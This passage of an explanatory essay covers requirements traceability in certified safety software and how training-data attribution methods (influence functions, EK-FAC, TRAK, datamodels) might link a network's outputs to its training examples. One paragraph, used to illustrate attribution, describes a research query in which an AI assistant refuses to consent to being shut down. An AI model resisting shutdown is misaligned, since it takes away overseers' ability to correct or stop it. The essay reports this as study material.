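The empty cell beside REQ_125 means that nobody tested that requirement. The coverage report confirms the gap by showing that `handle_fault` never ran, because T2 calls `check_range` directly and stops once it has reported a fault. A tester writes the missing test, T6, which feeds the controller a reading of −1 kPa and checks that the valve closes and the alarm sounds, as the requirement specifies. The team runs T6 on the current baseline, stores the result and fills in the cell. If the alarm sounds but the valve stays open, the team has found a real fault that went undetected because the requirement was untested.

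The orphan function, `average_readings`, is harder to find. It replaces each reading with the average of the last four and runs every time the controller handles a reading, so T3 and T4 exercise it fully and the coverage report shows no problem. An assessor finds it only by tracing from code back to requirements.

The programmer explains that the sensor was noisy and that the valve kept opening and closing. Averaging the last four readings addresses a real problem, but it makes the valve close later. If the pressure jumps from 200 to 320 kPa, the average goes to 230, 260, 290 and finally 320 over the next four readings, so the valve closes on the fourth high reading instead of the first. At 50 ms per reading, that is a delay of 150 ms. T3 didn't catch the delay because it holds the pressure steady before checking the valve.

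The team has two ways to resolve this. It can write a new requirement, REQ_127, to average the last four readings. This would be a derived requirement, so it goes to the safety engineers, who decide whether the tank can tolerate another 150 ms. If it can, the team adds T7, which tests a sudden rise in pressure. If it can't, the team removes the function, finds another way to reduce the noise, and runs T3 and T4 again. Both options require a change request and a new baseline for the matrix.

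The table has one more fault. T5 checks that a log entry appears after each valve command, but not that the entry has the correct time. The row for REQ_126 has no empty cells, and every line of `log_command` has run. A reviewer would have to read the requirement and the test side by side to notice the fault, so assessors still read a sample of links in a matrix that has passed every automatic check.

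### What studies of traceability have found

*Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) provides the most direct evidence that links are useful. In a controlled experiment, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of their tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect understanding of the problem more than programming skill. itemis, a software vendor, puts the total at 461 completed tasks. With the links, people were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

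These effects are large, and the experiment's design supports the causal conclusion that links helped people work out what to change. That matters for safety insofar as a bad change can introduce a hazard. But the experiment measured maintenance on paper and did not test whether links help an assessor find a dangerous fault.

In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Rempel and Mäder measured how completely the links in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects supported four development activities, then used regression to relate completeness to the rate of defects. For three of the four activities, more complete links went with fewer defects. Unlike Mäder and Egyed, they could not assign the links at random, so some of the difference may be due to careful teams both keeping good links and writing good code.

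Studies of the links that projects actually keep have found frequent deficiencies. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) compared the links that various safety guidelines prescribe with the links in seven safety-critical systems. None of the seven fully conformed to its guideline. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of the traceability documents that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. Almost all of them had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail. Links at the wrong level of detail made it very hard to understand why a particular link was there.

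Rempel attributes much of this to habit. Teams seldom plan their traceability and often add the links as an afterthought. People make mistakes when they create links by hand, and the mistakes often go unnoticed. Even correct links decay as the software changes. Outside regulated industries, the links may not exist at all. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports on a joint project between Blekinge Institute of Technology and a large telecommunications company. The researchers had come to help with software quality but discovered that the links between requirements and tests, which their solution depended on, were missing.

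None of these studies shows that traceability prevents accidents, and it is hard to see how one could. Serious failures of certified software are rare, so a study would need many systems to detect a difference. It would also need a comparison group, and regulators do not approve high-risk software without traces for the sake of an experiment. Traceability is also used alongside reviews, tests and independent checks, so a good safety record would not show how much the links had contributed.

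Defenders of traceability argue mainly that other checks depend on it. According to NASA, full test coverage of the requirements is virtually impossible without some form of traceability, because a team that doesn't know which test belongs to which requirement cannot tell whether it has tested them all. Rempel argues that links also help with safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use, because they let a team demonstrate efficiently that it has implemented and checked every safety requirement. On this view, links are worth having even without direct evidence about their effect on accidents. The argument is sound when the links are complete and correct, but the audits suggest that many projects don't have such links.

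Defenders of traceability could fairly say that the audits found missing links, which anyone can see, only because there were links to examine. That defense is weaker for false links, like the one between REQ_126 and T5, which stay hidden until somebody reads them. The value of links also seems to vary with the setting. In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners about links from requirements back to their original sources, such as interviews with users. They found that the benefits depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project environment.

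Audits show that even certified projects have imperfect trace links, so it would be unfair to demand perfection of training-data attribution. But the audits don't lower the standard for how easily a link can be checked. When a reviewer doubts a trace link, a competent engineer can usually settle the matter in minutes by reading a requirement and a short piece of code.

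## What stands in for design and code when a network is trained

A reviewer who doubts the link between requirement 123 and the tank controller's valve function can read the function. For a trained network, which has no such function, Borg (2019) asks in *Explainability First!* whether a trace should end at the source code that calls a machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights, or particular training examples. Borg thinks the answer may be several of these, because safety evidence is usually meant to be exhaustive.

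The reviewer checks something different at each endpoint. The library call is readable, but it is the same whether the network detects pedestrians or cats. The weights determine the network's behavior, but nobody can read them. Training examples are readable and specific, but they affect the behavior only through a whole training run.

### Matching the items one by one

Aravantinos and Diehl look for the parts of network training that play the same roles as the items a DO-178C project produces. They consider only supervised learning, in which every example is labeled with the correct answer, and assume a fixed dataset.

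| Ordinary software | Trained network | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements and high-level requirements | The same | Nothing |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration | These suffice to produce the network but do not describe how it works |
| Source code | The network's layers as they run in the product, written by hand, and the weights, produced by training | Most of the behavior comes from the part that nobody wrote |
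| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test datasets | Passing means a high enough score, since nobody expects every case to succeed |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None | There are no low-level requirements to test |
| Executable code | The same | Nothing |

The second row is the controversial one. Low-level requirements have to be exact enough to program from, and engineers can produce them only by breaking a problem into smaller problems. If they could do that for pedestrian detection, they could program the pieces by hand and would not need a network. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace low-level requirements with the information the training software needs to produce the network: the dataset, the architecture and the learning configuration (the loss function, settings, random seed and software versions).

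The three items that replace low-level requirements are sufficient to produce the network, just as low-level requirements are sufficient to produce code. But a reviewer can't compare a million photographs and a learning rate with the network the way they can compare a low-level requirement with code.

The argument depends on the kind of function a network performs, and some networks perform functions that engineers know how to specify. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. A reviewer could compare such a network's outputs with the algorithm's, so the missing design would matter much less.

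Aravantinos and Diehl regard the weights as memory more than code, because training changes the values of the program's variables but not its text. That makes weights look like DO-178C's parameter data items, such as configuration tables. The resemblance doesn't help much, because a reviewer can find out why a table sets the pressure limit at 300 kPa, but nobody could explain why a single weight has the value it does.

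Structural coverage analysis is also less useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron helps process every input to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) draws on a literature review and workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. It concludes that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, and it names code review and coverage testing as techniques that do not carry over.

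A few links remain easy to make. A team can link the weights to the dataset version that produced them, which Aravantinos and Diehl recommend because people easily lose track of that version. They also consider it essential to link the dataset to its sources, including sensor calibration and driver versions.

### The domain coverage model

Links from the dataset to the high-level requirements can also be easy to make but uninformative. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement to recognize obstacles in an urban context. Every photograph in the dataset shows a city, so every one traces to the requirement. The matrix has no gaps, but a reviewer can't tell from it why any particular photograph is there.

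They propose a new document between the requirement and the photographs, called a domain coverage model, which divides the requirement's domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each photograph traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement. The labels may need a similar model, for instance to make sure pedestrians' positions cover the whole picture. Writing down the parts can also expose disagreements about the requirement, such as whether a stretch of highway inside the city limits counts as urban.

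If too many photographs trace to one part, the part is too broad and the link justifies little. Parts with too few photographs are too narrow, and the team will struggle to fill them all. Aravantinos and Diehl do not define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that a team may have to adjust the model after seeing the data.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes, suggests borrowing pairwise coverage from software testing. Suppose a team describes each photograph by ten attributes, such as weather and type of road, with four possible values each. Collecting all 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, would be far too much work. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes occurs together in some photograph. With 45 pairs of attributes and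 16 pairs of values for each, the team has 720 pairs to cover. Where the risk is more severe, the team could require every triple of values from three different attributes, of which there are 7,680.

In 2019, Aravantinos and Diehl submitted their paper to SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, which rejected it. They published the reviews in full. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will fulfill its high-level requirements. Another thought the model looked much like existing models of operating situations and complained that the paper spent only about half a page on it.

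The first objection is partly unfair, because an ordinary trace link doesn't establish compliance either. But an ordinary link leads to code, which a reviewer can read to judge compliance. A link to a photograph of a roundabout leads only to evidence that somebody wanted the network to handle roundabouts. Whether the network does depends on the training, which the link doesn't cover.

### Tracing decisions instead of weights

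The most direct way to cover the training would be to link each weight to the photographs that influenced it most, which the training software could do automatically. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this idea as irrelevant in practice because nobody can interpret the role of a particular neuron. A reviewer who followed such a link could not judge the weight or its connection to the photograph.

Training-data attribution avoids half of this objection. It starts from a behavior, such as a missed pedestrian, and a reviewer can examine both that failure and the training photographs with the highest attribution scores. The connection between them still runs through the weights, so the reviewer can check it only indirectly, for instance by retraining the network without those photographs.

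Aravantinos and Diehl propose to trace the engineers' decisions, which a reviewer can understand even if the network is unreadable. Engineers find an architecture or a learning configuration by trial and error, so they can justify a version only by showing that it improves on the one before. They should therefore trace each version to the previous one and to that previous version's score on a chosen metric. For example, the team might record that it added a layer in version 17 and that the share of missed pedestrians fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. The metric has to suit the function, since mistaking a car for a pedestrian may be tolerable when the opposite mistake is not. If the team changes the metric, it must recheck the whole chain of versions.

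The reviewer who criticized the domain coverage model called this part an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that it would greatly hinder engineers and might reveal a supplier's production secrets. A developer could also easily cheat by handing over only the final network and claiming that the first attempt had succeeded. Aravantinos and Diehl consider countermeasures, such as a catalog of permitted starting networks and a limit of one new layer at a time, but some networks improve only after engineers have added several layers.

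Even an accurately recorded chain of decisions shows only that version 17 scored better than version 16, while an assessor needs to know whether version 17 is good enough. The new version could also miss fewer pedestrians overall but more of those in wheelchairs, and the better score would hide this. The chain explains why the network has a certain layer, but it doesn't explain any particular behavior of the network.

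### Whether a cause can serve as a justification

A requirements trace records a reason that a reviewer can examine and dispute, while an attribution score estimates a training example's effect. A good reason for including an example is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to have an effect.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people who are carrying umbrellas. An attribution method gives its highest scores for this behavior to 40 photographs, and retraining without them fixes the fault. The annotators had drawn no boxes around the people under umbrellas in those photographs. The scores correctly identified the cause, but it was a labeling mistake that no requirement justifies.

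The same thing can happen in ordinary code. The tank controller had a function, `average_readings`, that no requirement accounted for. A programmer could delete it, rerun the program and measure exactly how much it had delayed the valve, but the assessor would still want to know what the function was for.

A team may add data for a good reason, such as a hazard analysis that calls for 200 photographs of roundabouts at night, and the data may still have little effect on the trained model. The technical report reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that the influence of such data is uncertain and that a team cannot test it separately for each risk. Data added to reduce one risk may also interfere with the measures against others. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design such measures not to interfere with each other, so that they can verify each one separately.

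Labels provide the best argument for accepting a cause as a justification. The label on a photograph specifies what the network should output for it, so a labeled photograph is a very small requirement. If the network draws the right boxes on that photograph because it trained on it, the cause of the output is also its justification. But the network will mostly run on scenes that nobody labeled. When it marks a pedestrian on a new street, the labels it learned from justify only the boxes on their own photographs, and somebody has to judge whether the new scene is similar enough for those justifications to apply. For a language model pretrained on documents that its developers collected in bulk, the individual documents may have no justifications to apply.

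An attribution score therefore needs two additions before an assessor can use it as part of a trace. The team has to link the training example to a requirement, perhaps through a domain coverage model, and it has to show by tests or review that the behavior complies with that requirement. The score then connects what the data was for with what the data did. The possible combinations resemble the results of a structural coverage report:

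| Recorded purpose of the example | Estimated effect on the behavior | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement behind the behavior | Supports it | Keep the link and check a sample of such links |
| The requirement behind the behavior | Little or none | Find out whether many similar examples share the effect or the data failed to teach what it was for |
| The requirement behind the behavior | Works against it | Look for wrong labels or a conflict with other data |
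| Another requirement, or none | Supports it | Record a reason for the influence, or remove the example and retrain |

A skeptic might reply that an assessor shouldn't care where a behavior came from. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that the process that generates an engineering product does not make the product acceptable. Acceptance depends on the requirement, a way to check it, a rule for admitting the product, and what happens if the evidence falls short. In Tan's demonstration, an AI system wrote a program that produces the geometry of a wing spar, and Tan admitted it to the analysis because it passed all 23 automatic checks. Some later stress results looked favorable but did not pass, because there was too little evidence that the calculation had converged, so Tan referred them to engineering judgment.

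Tan writes about AI-generated engineering work, but the argument applies equally to a network's weights. Attribution would add little if tests could show whether the network meets a requirement. It is more useful for requirements that tests can check only on a sample of cases, which include nearly all the requirements for a pedestrian detector.

### How far training resembles compiling

Certified software already contains code that nobody wrote and few people read, because a compiler turns source code into object code, the instructions that the processor executes. Assessors normally accept traces that stop at the source code, but DO-178C makes an exception at Level A. If the compiler adds object code that the team cannot trace directly to source statements, the team must do additional verification to show that the added code is correct. For example, an Ada compiler may insert a check that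 prevents the program from reading past the end of an array, and the team must find, explain and verify the inserted instructions.

If training were a form of compiling, the dataset, architecture and learning configuration would be the source and the weights would be the object code. An assessor could then accept a trace that stops at the dataset. Training does resemble compiling in that both are automatic and both should give the same result when every input is the same, which for training includes the random seed.

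Training differs from compilation because a dataset does not fully define what counts as a correct translation. A programming language gives every statement a meaning, and the object code is correct if it preserves that meaning. The statement `return pressure_kpa > 300;` has one right answer for every pressure, including those nobody has tried. A dataset gives right answers only for the examples in it, so two networks trained with different seeds may both fit the dataset but disagree about a new photograph, and nothing in the dataset determines which network is the faithful translation.

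A later stage of the work resembles compiling much more closely. After training, engineers convert the network into a form that can run on the aircraft's computer. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to check that the conversion preserves the properties that the team verified. Let *f* be the true answer, *f*₁ the trained network and *f*₂ the converted one, and let *d* be the largest difference between two of them over the test inputs. Then:

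*d*(*f*, *f*₂) ≤ *d*(*f*, *f*₁) + *d*(*f*₁, *f*₂)

Suppose a network that estimates the distance to a runway must be accurate to within 5 m. If the trained network is never more than 3 m off on the test inputs, and the converted network never differs from it by more than 2 m on those inputs, the converted network will meet the limit on them.

The two networks agree more closely when the description of the network is more detailed. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the mathematical formulas, the number format, the order of the operations, and the use of the hardware. At the most detailed level, the outputs match bit for bit. The order of operations matters because computers round, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*).

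This method works because the engineers can run *f*₁ on any input. Training has no such reference. Valot and colleagues call *f* "the unknown function", and engineers know its values only where somebody has supplied the right answer. The compiler precedent therefore supports tracing the converted network back to the trained one, but it doesn't justify stopping the trace at the dataset.

Aravantinos and Diehl compare training with code generators, which write source code automatically. Assessors need an argument for trusting either one, but a person can at least inspect the code a generator produces. The Level A rule requires additional verification wherever the direct trace is missing, and that part of the rule does carry over to networks. A compiler usually inserts only a few sequences of instructions that need this verification, whereas all of a network's weights need it.

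### What the rules for learned components require

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe learned behavior fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Two standards organizations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are developing an aviation standard for machine learning. Their joint committee's presentation on it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

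EASA's answer is learning assurance, which its *MLEAP Final Report* describes as development assurance adapted to learning. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required and handles new inputs. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out a W-shaped process, which adds a learning phase to the usual V of design and testing. Engineers create datasets according to the requirements, choose the metrics and candidate architectures, train the network and evaluate it on the test dataset. They then convert it for the target computer and verify it again. A further step independently verifies that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

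According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects traceability throughout the pipeline, from raw data to deployed model, so that an auditor can establish how each version was produced. They add that this helps to find the root cause of an anomaly. But it links each version of the model to everything it trained on, so an auditor who wanted to know which photographs had made the network miss a sign would have a complete list of candidates and no way to narrow it down. EASA will at first accept only components that learn from labeled data before deployment, and none at Level A or B.

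The agency is now turning this guidance into rules. EASA published its proposal on 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech aviation authority (CAA). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the regulations of individual aviation domains.

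The SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, uses the same W-shaped process and stops at Level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first SAE ballot, and in August 2025 it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including use cases, is due in June 2027.

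The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes detailed rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in its roadmap, expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. This comes closer to a link for each output, but the link is to a requirement, not to data. The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the deployed model. It wants evidence about the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Because attribution concerns how a model came to be, it would probably interest the FAA less than it would interest EASA.

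For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach of ISO 26262 to AI components. It has clauses on datasets, safety analysis and deriving safety requirements for AI components. It handles data mainly at the level of whole datasets.

For industrial systems, TR 5469 sorts AI components into classes. Class I components can comply with existing standards such as IEC 61508. Class II components cannot do so directly, but a team can find other methods to establish the required properties. One of the report's Class II examples is a camera network for cars. An annex reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and marks most of the traceability links as applicable to AI, but it covers only Class I, so it does not show that ordinary traces work for neural networks.

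The report gives a much less optimistic assessment of models that learn from data. Developers choose training data instead of writing a specification, so no individual statement corresponds to an individual aspect of behavior, which makes that aspect hard to trace. Making the network smaller helps somewhat, but people still cannot understand what each parameter contributes to meeting the requirements. The report suggests dividing the network into modules as a pragmatic way to make it easier to trace and verify.

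TR 5469 is informative and imposes no requirements. Requirements are to come in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series still in draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, says readers should use Part 1 with the functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalog entry for the part containing examples, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

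As far as the published texts and descriptions show, none of these rules requires a link from an individual output to the training examples that influenced it. An applicant who submitted attribution results would do so voluntarily, most plausibly to support the search for root causes that EASA's pipeline records are supposed to make possible.

### A runway sign classifier at Level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tested how much of DO-178C a network can satisfy without any new rules. The study, a collaboration between NASA's Ames Research Center and the Technical University of Munich, uses a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images from a taxiing aircraft. The same network is used in three versions of the system, which differ in the level that applies. If the system only reads the signs aloud to the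 pilot, a failure has minor effects and Level D applies. A version that brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign could be Level C, and one that guides an aircraft without a pilot would be Level B or A.

The team used a flight simulator to produce about 1,000 pictures of signs at four airports and selected 500, with 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They also labeled about 50 frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. To meet its requirements, the network had to find more than 95% of the signs, and it found over 99% in the simulated and real test pictures combined.

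To fit the network into DO-178C, the team counted the training dataset as part of the high-level requirements. Reviewers then checked the pictures as they would written requirements, for accuracy, consistency and traceability to the requirements for the network. One network requirement specifies signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. For the tests, the team put the pictures in folders named after the requirements they covered, which is about as simple as the "REQ_123" comment. These links were enough because Level D doesn't require links to low-level requirements or code. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the necessary objectives.

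That conclusion seems right for Level D, although the setting made some objectives easy to meet. The network was not part of an aircraft project, so its requirements served as both system requirements and high-level requirements, and the link between the two held by definition. All of them were therefore derived requirements, but there was no formal safety assessment to send them to.

The 99% test score is weaker evidence than it appears. The team kept adding data and retraining until the score on the test dataset was high enough, whereas Aravantinos and Diehl reserve that dataset for the end, when a team plans no more changes. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on it requires careful control, because otherwise the results may not hold for new inputs. The score is also the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, so it doesn't include false alarms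 in ordinary pictures.

There are also few real pictures. Tan cites a rule of thumb that *n* independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If each of the 50 frames showed one sign and the network found every one, the result would support only a miss rate below roughly 6%, but the requirement is below 5%.

The team's handling of failures shows what a decision trace for data could look like. When the network missed signs, the most common causes were too few training pictures of some condition and misplaced boxes. The team corrected these problems and retrained the network. Each new picture had a reason and a requirement behind it, and the score improved. But the team could not tell from the score alone which new pictures had helped, or whether any had made something else worse.

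The FAA did something similar with a real product, Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, also at Level D. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed, in an approved issue paper, on how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network's assurance requirements were not reduced on the grounds that it was a small part of a larger system.

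Dmitriev and colleagues no longer claim that a network can comply from Level C upward, where the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage apply. They were still evaluating substitutes for those objectives. One is to combine dissimilar components so that each needs to meet only Level D. Others are measures of how many neurons the tests activate, simulated taxiing scenarios, and a monitor that detects abnormal conditions when neurons leave their normal range. These may well make the system safer, but none supplies the missing traceability links.

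Counting the training pictures as requirements also becomes a burden at Level C, where each of the 275 pictures would need a trace to the part of the implementation that satisfies it. No part of the weights corresponds to any one picture, so the nearest available substitute is an estimate of how much each picture affects what the network does.

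## How attribution methods link an output to training examples

Several methods estimate how much each of the 275 training pictures affects the runway sign classifier without retraining it 275 times. They account for different amounts of the training process, so a high score does not mean the same thing in all of them.

### Data weights and measured behavior

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that fits most of the methods. Each of the *n* training examples gets a data weight, a number that multiplies the example's loss during training. An example with data weight 1 counts normally, and an example with data weight 0 drops out of the training set. The list of all the data weights is *w*, and ordinary training uses a list of ones, **1**. The rest of the notation describes what happens to that list:

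- *A*(*w*) is the training algorithm, which turns the data weights into a trained network. Its output is the network's own weights, which researchers usually call parameters and write as θ. The architecture, the learning rate and every other choice apart from the data belong to *A*.
- φ(θ) is the measured behavior, a single number such as the loss on one photograph of a pedestrian under an umbrella.
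- *f*(*w*) = φ(*A*(*w*)) combines the two and gives the behavior that would result from training with the data weights *w*.

A link between a behavior and training example *i* is then a claim about how *f* changes when *w*ᵢ changes. An attribution method approximates *f* with a formula that is quick to compute.

### The influence function, worked by hand

The usual approximation treats *f* as a straight line near ordinary training:

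*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(**1**) + *s*₁(*w*₁ − 1) + *s*₂(*w*₂ − 1) + … + *s*ₙ(*w*ₙ − 1)

Here *s*ᵢ is the slope of *f* with respect to *w*ᵢ when every data weight is 1. The list of slopes is the influence function, and each slope is an attribution score. Removing example *i* changes its data weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in behavior is −*s*ᵢ. The predicted change from removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their slopes.

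Suppose the "network" has a single parameter, training sets it to the weighted mean of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and the measured behavior is the parameter itself. With all five numbers the result is 30/5 = 6. If the data weight of 14 is *w* and the others stay at 1, then

*f* = (16 + 14*w*) / (4 + *w*)

The slope of this function is 40/(4 + *w*)², which is 40/25 = 1.6 at *w* = 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing 14 will shift the mean by −1.6, to 4.4. The actual mean of the remaining four numbers is 16/4 = 4, a shift of −2. The predicted shift is too small because the slope increases as the data weight of 14 drops, reaching 2.5 at *w* = 0.

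| Removed | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.8 | +1 |
| One of the 4s | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | −1.6 | −2 |
| 6 and 14 | −1.6 | −2.67 |

For a single number *x*, the predicted shift is −(*x* − 6)/5 and the actual shift is −(*x* − 6)/4. With a million numbers, the divisors would be 1,000,000 and 999,999, and the error would hardly matter. The last row shows a more persistent problem. The number 6 has a score of zero because it equals the mean, but once 14 is removed, removing 6 too lowers the mean from 4 to 3.33. Removing an example with a score of zero would have little effect on its own, but the example may still matter as part of a group.

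The sign of a score depends on φ. If φ is a loss, a positive slope means the example increased the loss. Many methods flip the sign or measure the probability of an output instead, so that a positive score means the example supported the output.

### Scores from the curvature of the loss

A neural network has no explicit formula for *f*, as the mean does, but the slope of *f* can still be computed from the final parameters alone if training ended at the exact minimum of the loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this calculation from statistics into deep learning.

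At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. A slightly larger data weight for one example upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the other examples pull back equally hard. The strength of that pull depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian *H* records. The Hessian is a table of how the gradient for each parameter changes when any parameter moves. The resulting score is

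*s*ᵢ = −(1/*n*) ∇φ · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ᵢ

where ∇φ is the gradient of the measured behavior and ∇*L*ᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss. If the loss for a number *x* is (θ − *x*)²/2, the gradient for 14 at θ = 6 is −8, and both *H* and ∇φ are 1. The score is −(1/5) × (−8) = 1.6, the same as before.

Including the Hessian, *H*, can change whether a training example appears to help or hurt a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored each training image for its effect on one test image of a 7. Without *H*, every 7 in the training set appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. With *H*, many of the 7s appeared to hurt. A reviewer who approved links because the labels matched would therefore have approved incorrect links.

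For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *H* would have more than two quintillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the gradient of the behavior through repeated calculations that need much less computation. Multiplying that estimate by a training example's gradient then gives the example's score.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, neither of which is generally true of neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that influence functions match retraining poorly for such networks. They describe the scores as approximating the effect of a more local change, in which the finished network's parameters are adjusted to fit example *i* slightly better, with penalties for changing the other predictions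 or moving far from the original parameters. The calculation replaces *H* with a related matrix plus a small constant, which guarantees that the inverse exists.

A high score indicates that the finished network would respond strongly if the example were given slightly more emphasis. An assessor would want to know something slightly different, which is how the network would behave if it had been trained without the example. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the effect of this small adjustment in emphasis and left open how well that effect reflects training as a whole.

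They made the calculation feasible for language models of up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full curvature table would have 16 trillion entries. The two matrices together have 17 million. EK-FAC then adds 4 million correction factors estimated from sampled gradients.

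The method must still compute a gradient for every candidate training text, which for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. First, they computed gradients only for the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter misses influential texts that express a similar idea in different words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many queries, held them in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they calculated influence using only some of each model's parameters.

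Each query produces a ranked list of training texts. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. A reviewer can easily read these lists but cannot tell from them whether a text belongs there.

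Researchers now use EK-FAC mostly as a component of other methods. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method, ASTRA, that uses it as the starting point for a more accurate iterative calculation.

### Keeping an index of gradients

If a team wants to ask about new behaviors every week, it makes sense to compute the training gradients once and store them. But storing them takes a lot of space, since each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. TRAK, a 2023 method, makes each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix. This random projection roughly preserves how well two gradients line up, which the score depends on.

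TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model around its final parameters. With *G* as the table of all the shortened training gradients, the basic score is

*s*ᵢ ≈ *q* · (*G*ᵀ*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *q* is the shortened gradient of the query, *g*ᵢ is that of the training example, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. *G*ᵀ*G* stands in for the Hessian, and it is small enough to invert because the gradients are short. TRAK then averages its estimates over a few trained networks.

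Shorter gradients take less space but lose information. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) eases this tradeoff. The methods that followed TRAK, such as LoGRA and TrackStar, turn each layer's gradient into a small table. LoRIF stores that table as the product of two thin ones, so a table of 100 by 100 numbers can shrink from 10,000 entries to 200. It also keeps only the main directions of curvature. In one test with about 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, LoRIF took 7 seconds and LoGRA took 211, mainly because LoRIF had less data to load. Li and colleagues also built an index for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which they believe is the first reusable one at that scale.

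An index helps with certification because a team can include it in the same baseline as the network, and an assessor could then query the same index months later. But the gradients are valid only for the parameters at which the team computed them, so every retrained version needs a new index, just as changed code needs its traces reviewed again.

### Regression over many retrained networks

Datamodels, a method from 2022, score training examples without using gradients. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method trains a network on each of many random subsets of the training data and measures each network's behavior. It then fits a linear regression to predict a network's behavior based on which examples were in its subset. Each example's coefficient is its score.

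Datamodel scores are based on real training runs, but those runs use less data than the full training set. For example, the five numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14 have ten subsets of three. The six that contain 14 have an average mean of 7.33 and the four that don't have an average mean of 4, a difference of 3.33. Removing 14 from the full set shifts the mean by only 2, because each number carries less weight in a set of five than in a set of three. The record behind a datamodel score therefore has to include the subset size.

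Few teams had enough compute to train a large network as many times as datamodels require. TRAK was a replacement that needed much less compute. Retraining on random subsets is now used mostly to test other methods.

### Scores that follow the training run

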